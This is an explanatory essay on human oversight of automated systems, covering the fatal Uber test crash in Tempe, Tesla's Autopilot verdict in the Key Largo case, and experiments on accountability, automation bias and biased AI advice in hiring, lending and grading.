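Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to note unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the driver. This change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that it also added to the driver's work and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence would have reminded the driver to pay attention.

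A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez for the whole trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down at the area where she had placed her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

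Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Supervisors could have found the problem earlier, but they rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phone use; it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked footage of Vasquez, who received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

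Regular checks would not have taken long. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, about 16 operators per supervisor. Watching ten minutes of footage per operator each week would have taken a supervisor less than three hours. If Vasquez had behaved on other shifts as she did on this one, a ten-minute sample would very probably have shown her looking down.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system less carefully. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient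 oversight of testing.

### Who faced charges in Tempe

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so its prosecutor asked another county to decide on charges. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her one-page letter gives no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the collision video probably didn't show events accurately.

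Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had removed the second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

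Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. Because of the settlement, no jury weighed Uber's decisions against Vasquez's conduct.

### Key Largo: warnings a driver could reset

George McGee was driving his Tesla home from work on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. During a call to an airline, he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet that Benavides was standing beside. According to CleanTechnica (2025), data retrieved from the car showed that McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph and then used the accelerator to reach 62 mph. He said the car gave him no visual or audible warning before the crash.

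Tesla's Autopilot required the driver to pay constant attention. Tesla checked this by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, which it took as a sign that the driver was holding it. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers found ways to fool the sensor, such as wedging an orange into the wheel. The sensor also couldn't detect where a driver was looking, so a driver holding the wheel could pass the check while looking at a phone.

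If a driver ignored the warnings, Autopilot switched itself off, which Tesla called a "strikeout". The driver could turn it back on by stopping, shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims argued that a longer wait before he could use Autopilot again would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this too speculative, but the judge allowed the jury to consider it.

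The strikeouts show that the car could respond to McGee's inattention without changing what he did next. A longer lockout would have helped only if he had driven more carefully without Autopilot. He might have picked up his phone anyway, in a car that no longer kept its lane or its distance from the car ahead. But the car had data showing that he was repeatedly inattentive, and it imposed almost the same small inconvenience each time.

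Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways with limited access and no stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee was on a two-lane county road. Quimbee, a website that summarises court cases for law students, notes the allegation that drivers could activate Autopilot on any road with lane markings. Uber's software restricted its test system to routes that Uber had already mapped, while Tesla relied on drivers to read and follow its instructions. According to Stempel (2025), the judge also allowed a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

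Tesla's marketing may have undermined the instructions. In a 2016 promotional video for Autopilot, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A buyer who believed this could reasonably think the attention warnings were a formality.

### The verdict and the appeal

McGee had already settled with Benavides's family, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla's lawyers argued that he was solely responsible. Judge Beth Bloom had ruled before the trial that his admitted carelessness did not settle whether he was, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also allowed the victims to seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

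In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. That left about two-thirds with McGee. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the victims' total losses at about $130 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

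Records from the car helped both sides. The speed data supported Tesla's case against McGee, because he had pressed the accelerator himself. The strikeouts supported the victims' claim that Tesla's monitoring was too weak. After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked for a new one, partly because the court had admitted "data-related evidence." Judge Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

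Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again blamed the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

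### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone", from NIST's reading list, is named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When automation fails, the person closest to the machine takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the company behind the system.

The criminal case in Tempe matches this description in one respect, because Vasquez was the only person or organisation prosecuted. She had no say over the one-second wait, the disabled Volvo brakes, the software's handling of pedestrians or the decision to have her work alone, all of which made a crash more likely or more serious.

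However, Vasquez could have taken control of the car immediately by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob, and NTSB found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact. But NTSB also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and Uber caught 18 other operators using phones, which suggests that she wasn't a rare exception. A company that knows such lapses are likely has a responsibility to plan for them. Elish's idea therefore explains why it was unfair for the criminal blame to stop at Vasquez, but it doesn't show that she deserved none.

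It fits Key Largo less well. McGee had more control than Vasquez in some ways, since he chose the road and the speed, yet the jury still held Tesla partly responsible and punished it heavily. The type of case probably explains much of the difference. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, while a product liability jury can find that a careless driver and a defective design both contributed, and divide the fault between them. The Key Largo victims were also bystanders, so jurors could blame the driver without denying the victims compensation. In an earlier Autopilot trial, a driver who had been drinking sued Tesla, and the jury cleared the company.

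The outcome in Key Largo could still change. If the appeals court accepts that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, he will bear all the legal blame, and the outcome will be much more like the one in Tempe.

### Three controls in two cars

Both cars had a person assigned to watch, an interface between that person and the automation, and a record of what happened.

| Control | Tempe | Key Largo |
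|---|---|---|
| Person assigned to watch | A trained employee, working alone | The car's owner, relying on a manual and on-screen warnings |
| Interface | No live check on attention; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | A check for hands on the wheel; a lockout the driver could quickly reset |
| Record | Video of the operator, which supervisors rarely reviewed | Speed data and 23 strikeouts, which became evidence in court |

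In Tempe, video showed evidence that Vasquez was distracted, but no supervisor looked at it in time. Better detection might have helped there. In Key Largo, the car registered McGee's failure to respond to warnings 23 times, so Tesla needed a stronger response to what its system had already detected. The activity logs of AI agents may likewise be complete without anyone reading them or acting on them.

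Without the video and phone data, investigators might have accepted that Vasquez was using Uber's tablet, and without the strikeouts the jury would have known less about Tesla's design. Records that people consult only after a death can improve accountability in this way, but they can't protect the person who died. To prevent harm, Uber's supervisors needed to review footage during the months before the crash, and Tesla's system needed to respond to the pattern of strikeouts.

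### What changed in monitoring and reporting

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car and the Volvo safety systems switched on. If the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. NTSB judged that the design of these changes begins to address the failures in oversight, but it gave no figures on how often operators looked away before and after.

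Comparing crash rates wouldn't settle the matter either. Uber had restarted testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph in Tempe. It had also changed its software, training, staffing and shift lengths, so any improvement could have several causes. A better measure would be how often the camera chimed per hour of driving, and whether that rate fell as operators got used to it. Uber would also need to check that operators weren't learning to keep their faces towards the road while thinking about something else.

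McGee's 23 strikeouts are evidence that this lockout didn't change one driver's behaviour, but other drivers may have paid more attention after their first. A manufacturer could test whether a longer lockout works better by randomly giving some cars a lockout that ends when the driver shifts into park and others one that lasts until the next day, then comparing how often drivers in each group ignored warnings. Crashes are too rare for a small trial to show a difference in deaths, but repeated inattention is common enough to measure.

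Crash reports would have given regulators little warning before the Tempe crash that Uber's operators were watching their phones. Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a pedestrian vandalised it. NTSB therefore recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety reports before testing on public roads, and check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators.

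Mandatory crash reports can still reveal patterns across companies, but regulators also need to know how far the cars have driven. Suppose a company reports 30 crashes in 100 million miles one year and 45 in 200 million miles the next. Crashes have risen by half, but the crash rate has fallen by a quarter. The lower rate wouldn't show that reporting caused the improvement, because the cars may have driven on easier roads or received better software.

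Lawsuits might also influence design. A manufacturers' association told the appeals court that the Key Largo verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that such verdicts give companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a stake in the outcome. A carmaker that fears a $200 million award has a reason to strengthen its lockouts, but it could also add more warnings to the manual, which would improve its legal defense more than its drivers' safety.

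## Experiments that held people accountable for checking a machine

Test drivers may watch the road more carefully if they expect someone to ask them about it. This is one reason to review footage of them, which Uber rarely did. Psychologists have tested the effect of this kind of accountability since the 1980s, first on people making judgements unaided and later on people using automated aids. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments and made no clear difference in others. In one experiment, people relied more on an algorithm when making the kind of decision that others scrutinise.

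### The conditions under which accountability helps

Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Psychologists are more interested in how expecting to answer to a forum affects the actor's thinking. They usually define accountability as pressure to justify a judgement to someone who will evaluate it, according to Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*.

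*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises the early experiments, many of them by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Accountable people gave less weight to the information they received first and thought more thoroughly and self-critically. But when they expected to justify themselves to someone with a different opinion, some thought harder about their view and others simply moved towards that person's position.

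A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. It also worked better when the audience cared about how people reached a judgement, as well as whether it was right. Part of the explanation is that agreeing with the audience takes much less effort than checking. A person who can't guess the preferred answer has to prepare for any objection, which is best done by examining the evidence.

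Wilkins notes that people at work rarely face an unknown audience. A radiologist who answers to the manager who bought the brain-scan tool can guess that the manager would like her to accept most of its scores. She would find it harder to guess what was wanted if she answered to a colleague in another department who had no stake in the purchase.

The timing of scrutiny may also matter after the first decision. Lab Manager describes research on biased decisions, such as favouring a friend at work. People who had suppressed a bias under scrutiny tended to return to it when the scrutiny ended, while people who had made biased decisions without scrutiny stuck with them after scrutiny began. If the same is true of people reviewing AI, a hospital that starts checking its radiologists after they have routinely accepted the AI's output for a year may change little.

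Researchers distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached those results. Under outcome accountability, a radiologist would have to explain a missed bleed. Under process accountability, she would have to explain how she read a scan even if her diagnosis was correct. Researchers have not settled which produces better judgements, and Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks whether any one answer holds in all circumstances.

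### Students and pilots with automated aids

In Skitka's flight simulation, 23% of the students with an automated aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a remedy in an experiment they published in 2000, making some students accountable for their work with an imperfect aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

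Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, where 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

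In most such experiments the researcher is in the room, and people may try harder because an authority figure is watching. Wilkins tried to remove this influence. He had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner, telling half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was collecting no data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the scores of both player and partner, but not in the other eight measures, including how prepared people felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability. The differences he did find could come from either the first group's expectation of an interview or the second group's belief that nobody was recording the game.

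A study of professional pilots was less encouraging. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong direction. Holding some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. In a later analysis, however, the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same association between feeling accountable and checking in both students and pilots. Its short summary omits the comparison between pilots the researchers had made accountable and the other pilots, so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that holding pilots accountable had made them check more.

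The association can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because the researchers didn't randomly assign pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that feeling accountable has no effect on errors, and that ten careful pilots make one error each while ten careless ones make three each. If eight of the careful pilots and two of the careless ones say they feel accountable, those ten will average 1.4 errors and the other ten will average 2.6.

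The influence could also run the other way, since pilots who noticed that they had checked thoroughly might have described themselves as accountable when asked afterwards. The pilots' memories weren't entirely reliable either. Some remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there.

It isn't clear why assigned accountability helped the students and not the pilots. Pilots already answer to an airline and a licensing authority, so a researcher's instruction may have added little to habits built up over years. If so, the students' results may be a poor guide to radiologists, who also have a professional duty to explain their decisions. Alternatively, the pilots' study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

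### A bonus for accuracy and the effort of a correction

More recent experiments have used online workers and modern AI tasks. The largest, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, which let them control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and decided whether the figure given for each was right.

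Beck and colleagues varied three things at random:

- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- People who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

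Neither the early errors nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may have thought they had little chance of winning it. The bonus also differs from accountability, because it rewarded accuracy and nobody asked participants to explain a decision.

Motivation may also have had so little effect because participants lacked the knowledge to catch some errors. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't find such an error by trying harder, so in these cases training would probably help more than scrutiny.

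Having to type in the correct figure made people reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but mistakenly rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% when they had to type and 66% when they didn't, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In the abstract of the final version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) mention the extra missed errors but not the drop in mistaken rejections.

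That drop could matter more in practice, because most working systems are right far more often than the one in the experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that the typing requirement makes reviewers miss three more of every 100 wrong figures and mistakenly reject eight fewer of every 100 correct ones. At the experiment's mix of right and wrong figures, this would raise accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, close to the observed difference. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers checking 1,000 figures would miss one or two more errors and make 76 fewer mistaken rejections. The requirement would clearly be worth the extra effort if both mistakes were equally harmful, but the case for it would be much weaker if a missed error could kill a patient.

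People who had expressed scepticism of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. As with the pilots who felt accountable, the researchers did not assign these attitudes, so an organisation can't assume that making its reviewers more sceptical would produce the same results.

### When scrutiny increases reliance on an algorithm

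If people respond to accountability by looking for a decision they can defend, the machine's recommendation may seem the safest choice. Aghazadeh and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment on house prices. Participants imagined owning a house, estimated its value, received an estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure.

Half were deciding whether to sell the house. The others were stating its value on an application for a business loan, which Aghazadeh and colleagues treated as the more accountable setting because an outsider would review the figure. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

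*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

When participants saw no accuracy rate for the algorithm, they relied on it more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this. They suspected that people wanted to appear objective, so they ran another experiment using only the loan application. They gave some people the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those with the goal of being objective had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the human adviser.

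Showing people a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased their reliance on the human adviser in both settings. It increased reliance on the algorithm by less when people were filling in the loan application, perhaps because scrutiny made them think more about the errors the rate implied. An organisation that wants reviewers to think critically could therefore show them how often the tool is wrong.

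This is limited evidence that accountability causes automation bias. The accountability came from the type of decision, not from an instruction to answer for it, and a loan applicant has a particular reason to want a high valuation. The experiment also measured only how much people moved towards the advice, which is sensible when the advice is good, so greater reliance may have improved some answers.

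Following an algorithm's advice may protect people from blame less than they hope. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how observers judge people who act on advice. When someone followed advice, observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one, a difference of two to three points. Observers punished people about equally whichever adviser they had followed. The study concerned selfish and generous choices, so observers might react differently to a radiologist who missed a bleed because the software missed it.

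### What a reviewer should answer for

Reminding people that they are responsible seems to do little by itself. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (2024) describes a hiring study in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help them. Replacing a single overall score with separate ratings on several factors did help. Oregon's "I am responsible for this" test resembles the reminder that failed, although Oregon combines it with instructions on what to verify.

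Screen design may also weaken the sense of responsibility that such a reminder is meant to create. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that accountability could erode if computer systems make users feel less like moral agents. A recruiter who sees only a score of 3.2 has little to take responsibility for except agreeing with it. Separate ratings for experience, skills and languages give the recruiter something specific to dispute.

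The experiments most strongly support holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, but ordinary results are a poor way to measure this when a system is usually right. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the illustrative reviewer from the earlier table does only slightly better than a colleague who accepts everything without looking, and if it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer does worse.

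A manager who judged reviewers only on final results would therefore learn almost nothing about who was checking, and might reward the person who wasn't. The manager would learn more by mixing in known errors, as in the test for hiring software.

Rewards also need careful design. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces overreliance on AI advice partly to incentives that don't match the goal of making good decisions. Static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of performance, while dynamic ones reduced overreliance and improved the combined results of people and AI. In a hospital, for example, a fixed payment for each override would encourage radiologists to reject sound scores, and a fixed penalty would encourage them to accept bad ones.

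Reviewers are usually accountable for speed as well. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and time pressure push people to accept a system's output routinely instead of scrutinizing it carefully, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. A radiologist who must explain her hourly count every Friday, but her reading of a scan only after a disaster, can tell that her employer cares more about speed. Holding her accountable for accuracy too, without relaxing the target, would leave her with two demands that she can't always meet together.

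### Signing an approval and explaining it

A signature identifies who must answer for a decision, which is useful when something goes wrong. It is a weak check on the quality of review, because reviewers sign after they have made up their minds and the signature looks the same however carefully they worked. Reviewing the process means asking what the person examined, what they concluded before they saw the AI's answer, and why they accepted or rejected it. If reviewers know beforehand that someone might ask these questions, they have a reason to work in a way they can explain.

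The hospital could pick a few cases at random each month and have a radiologist from another department review them with the doctor who handled them. If a doctor approves one score in ten without opening the scan, a random sample of 10 approvals has a 65% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance.

These checks should include approvals as well as overrides. Many organisations would naturally ask for a written reason only when someone disagrees with the system, which adds work to one answer and not the other, as the typing requirement did in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would also reject fewer AI recommendations if every rejection needed extra documentation. Until someone tests this, a safer design would require equal effort for both answers. Beck and colleagues also suggest having one group judge whether outputs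 are right and a separate group correct the rejected ones.

Such a conversation needs records from the time of the decision, since the pilots who remembered cues that weren't there could have sincerely described their checks inaccurately. Time stamps alone are not enough, because participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. A time stamp could show that a doctor approved a scan in two seconds, but not that a doctor looked at it for a minute and misread it.

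Recording people's judgement before they see the machine's advice would reveal more. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used this method with 302 people identifying fake reviews. They made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers separate people who used the advice to correct a mistake from those who abandoned a correct answer because of it. A hospital that kept the same records could ask a radiologist why she changed her mind about a particular scan.

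Under process accountability, people can learn to produce a good record without checking carefully. A doctor might open every scan for the required time and type a standard reason, much as developers paste standard disclaimers into model cards. Questions from a knowledgeable colleague are harder to answer with a standard phrase, but they take more staff time. Most of the experiments were also short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A hospital that introduced such questioning would need to compare the errors its radiologists catch in the first month with those they catch a year later.

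## Hiring and lending staff reviewing biased recommendations

Most of the accountability experiments used students or online workers, on tasks where an error was easy to define. Discrimination is harder to check for, because a biased recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants. Some of the professionals received advice from a system that took gender and nationality into account. They always had the final say, but they did not remove the bias.

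### Real applicants and two kinds of system

The researchers wanted choices with real consequences, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers as a stand-in for work, and averaged 61 correct sums. They also made a decision that stood in for repaying a loan. After an investment had turned a loan of 100 points into 300, they chose how much of the 300 to return, and the average was 108. The applicants gave their age, gender, nationality, education and income, and the researchers turned their answers to questions about motivation and self-confidence into an "interview" score.

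The team then trained separate hiring and lending models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used all six characteristics, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried reweighting the training examples to offset bias, but couldn't get this method to protect both characteristics at once. Leaving them out reduced accuracy from about 91–92% to 84.5%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

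The models were fair only in the sense that they could not favour men for being men, but they could still produce unequal results for men and women. For example, a model that is not given gender can still favour men if it scores people with high incomes more favourably and men in the data earn more.

### Twelve choices and a warning

In the summer of 2023, 460 of the professionals chose without AI, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender or nationality, but not both.

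Recruiters earned four points for every sum their chosen applicant had got right, minus a 100-point wage. Each 100 points were worth €4.30, so a recruiter who chose an applicant with 61 correct sums earned 144 points, or about €6.20. Lenders earned whatever the applicant had repaid. The researchers paid each professional for one of the 12 choices, and applicants received extra money only if someone selected them.

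Before choosing, the professionals stated how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with an AI system then saw its preferences in the same format. The researchers told people with the generic system that it included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told people with the fair system that relying on it would ensure they didn't discriminate.

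For each pair of applicants, the screen showed an overall grade for each person and a grade for every characteristic. A recruiter using the generic system could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". Few real hiring tools show their scoring this openly. The professionals could interpret the output and were free to disregard it, two of the abilities that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires.

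### What the professionals chose

The professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even when the system graded that applicant two levels above the other. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the fair system more often than the generic one, but the professionals followed both equally. The table compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the systems recommended.

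| Average result | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants the lenders chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by applicants the system recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by applicants the system recommended | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random, and the advice didn't help because they mostly ignored it.

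Without AI, recruiters tended to favour women and Germans, while lenders showed no clear preference on either characteristic. When Gaudeul and colleagues report that the fair system reduced gender bias, they mean that it removed the preference for women. The system did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants.

The generic system moved choices in the direction of its own bias, against women and Italians. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the tilt towards women turned into discrimination against them, but in the detailed results of the team's longer report, this reversal appears mainly among male professionals. The conference paper gives the size of these shifts only in charts, but they are probably small, since even the strongest recommendations moved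 choices five points from an even split.

The reviewers did affect the bias. Suppose a system always recommended the man when a man and a woman competed, and reviewers followed its advice 55% of the time. Men would win 55% of those contests instead of all of them. But reviewers who are as likely to override good advice as bad also make decisions less accurate. If the system were right 80% of the time and they still followed it 55% of the time, they would be right only 53% of the time.

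Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether accurate advice might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a recruiter might hire a man over a woman unless she is at least two points better. If her work would be of quality 7 and his 6, a recruiter with an accurate system sees those scores and always hires the man. Without the system, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. In the experiment, people's stated preferences predicted whom they chose, but no more strongly with AI than without it.

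The warning about discrimination seems to have had little effect. People given the generic system rated it just as fair as others rated the fair one. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its advice, so a survey of how reviewers use a system would have revealed little about what they did.

### Company interests and the wish for guidance

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The volunteers distinguished between their own biases, their employer's and society's, but they saw their job as representing the employer. Gaudeul and colleagues found no willingness to challenge the employer's guidelines. When the employer's interests conflicted with the volunteers' own view of fairness, they put the employer's interests first.

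This is a serious problem for any law that relies on the reviewer's conscience, because a recruiter who defers to the bank will correct a biased ranking only if the bank wants it corrected. The payments in the experiment created a similar conflict. Recruiters earned nothing for treating applicants equally. Following the generic system would have earned them about 84 cents more than their actual hires did, and following the fair system about 22 cents more.

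The volunteers also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without either, they could not tell which of their overrides were mistakes. They were happy to let AI analyse data but trusted themselves more to judge "soft" qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias and testing the fairness of people's final decisions, as well as testing the model beforehand. EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals follow reasonably from the results, but the team didn't test them.

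### Limits of the experiment

Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a real job, and recruiters had little reason to think that age or education would predict how well someone adds. Their near-random choices may reflect guesswork as much as distrust of AI, although the conference paper attributes them to "algorithm aversion", a tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. At work, recruiters would have a CV, colleagues to consult and a conversation with the candidate, and the difference between a good choice and a bad one would be more than a few cents.

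The systems' advantage may be exaggerated too. The team had only 528 applicants, so it checked the models by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the applicants and did not keep a separate group for a final test. It also excluded hundreds of professionals who failed questions about the instructions, so the rest probably understood the system better than an average user would.

The experiment therefore can't show how much discrimination a bank's reviewers would let through. But final authority, a visible explanation and an explicit warning were not enough to cancel the system's bias, even among people who make such choices professionally.

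### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

The professionals knew that their advice came from a machine, so the experiment can't show whether they would have treated a colleague's advice differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The researchers randomly described the mark as coming from either a colleague or an AI system.

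They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers saw a list showing which answers were right before giving their own mark. The researchers measured the distance between that mark and the fair one, which they called the grading fairness gap.

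When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average remaining error was 1.39 points if teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' subject, county, and characteristics such as age and experience, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.50). Dividing 0.30 by 1.39 gives the 22% in the paper's abstract, which is the relative increase in the remaining error, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI.

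Much of the error remained under both labels, which may be the more striking result. Teachers could have worked out the right mark by counting ticks, but on average they corrected only about 54% of the three-point error when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 47% when it was labelled as an AI's. Most of the failure came from a tendency to stay near the first mark they saw, and the AI label made this somewhat worse.

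When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The average gap was about 1.9 points for a colleague's mark and 1.8 for an AI's, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. Teachers at a school that used AI marking might therefore be worse at correcting marks that are too low than marks that are too high.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, and the researchers asked about ability only after teachers had given their mark. The effect appeared larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between these groups are uncertain.

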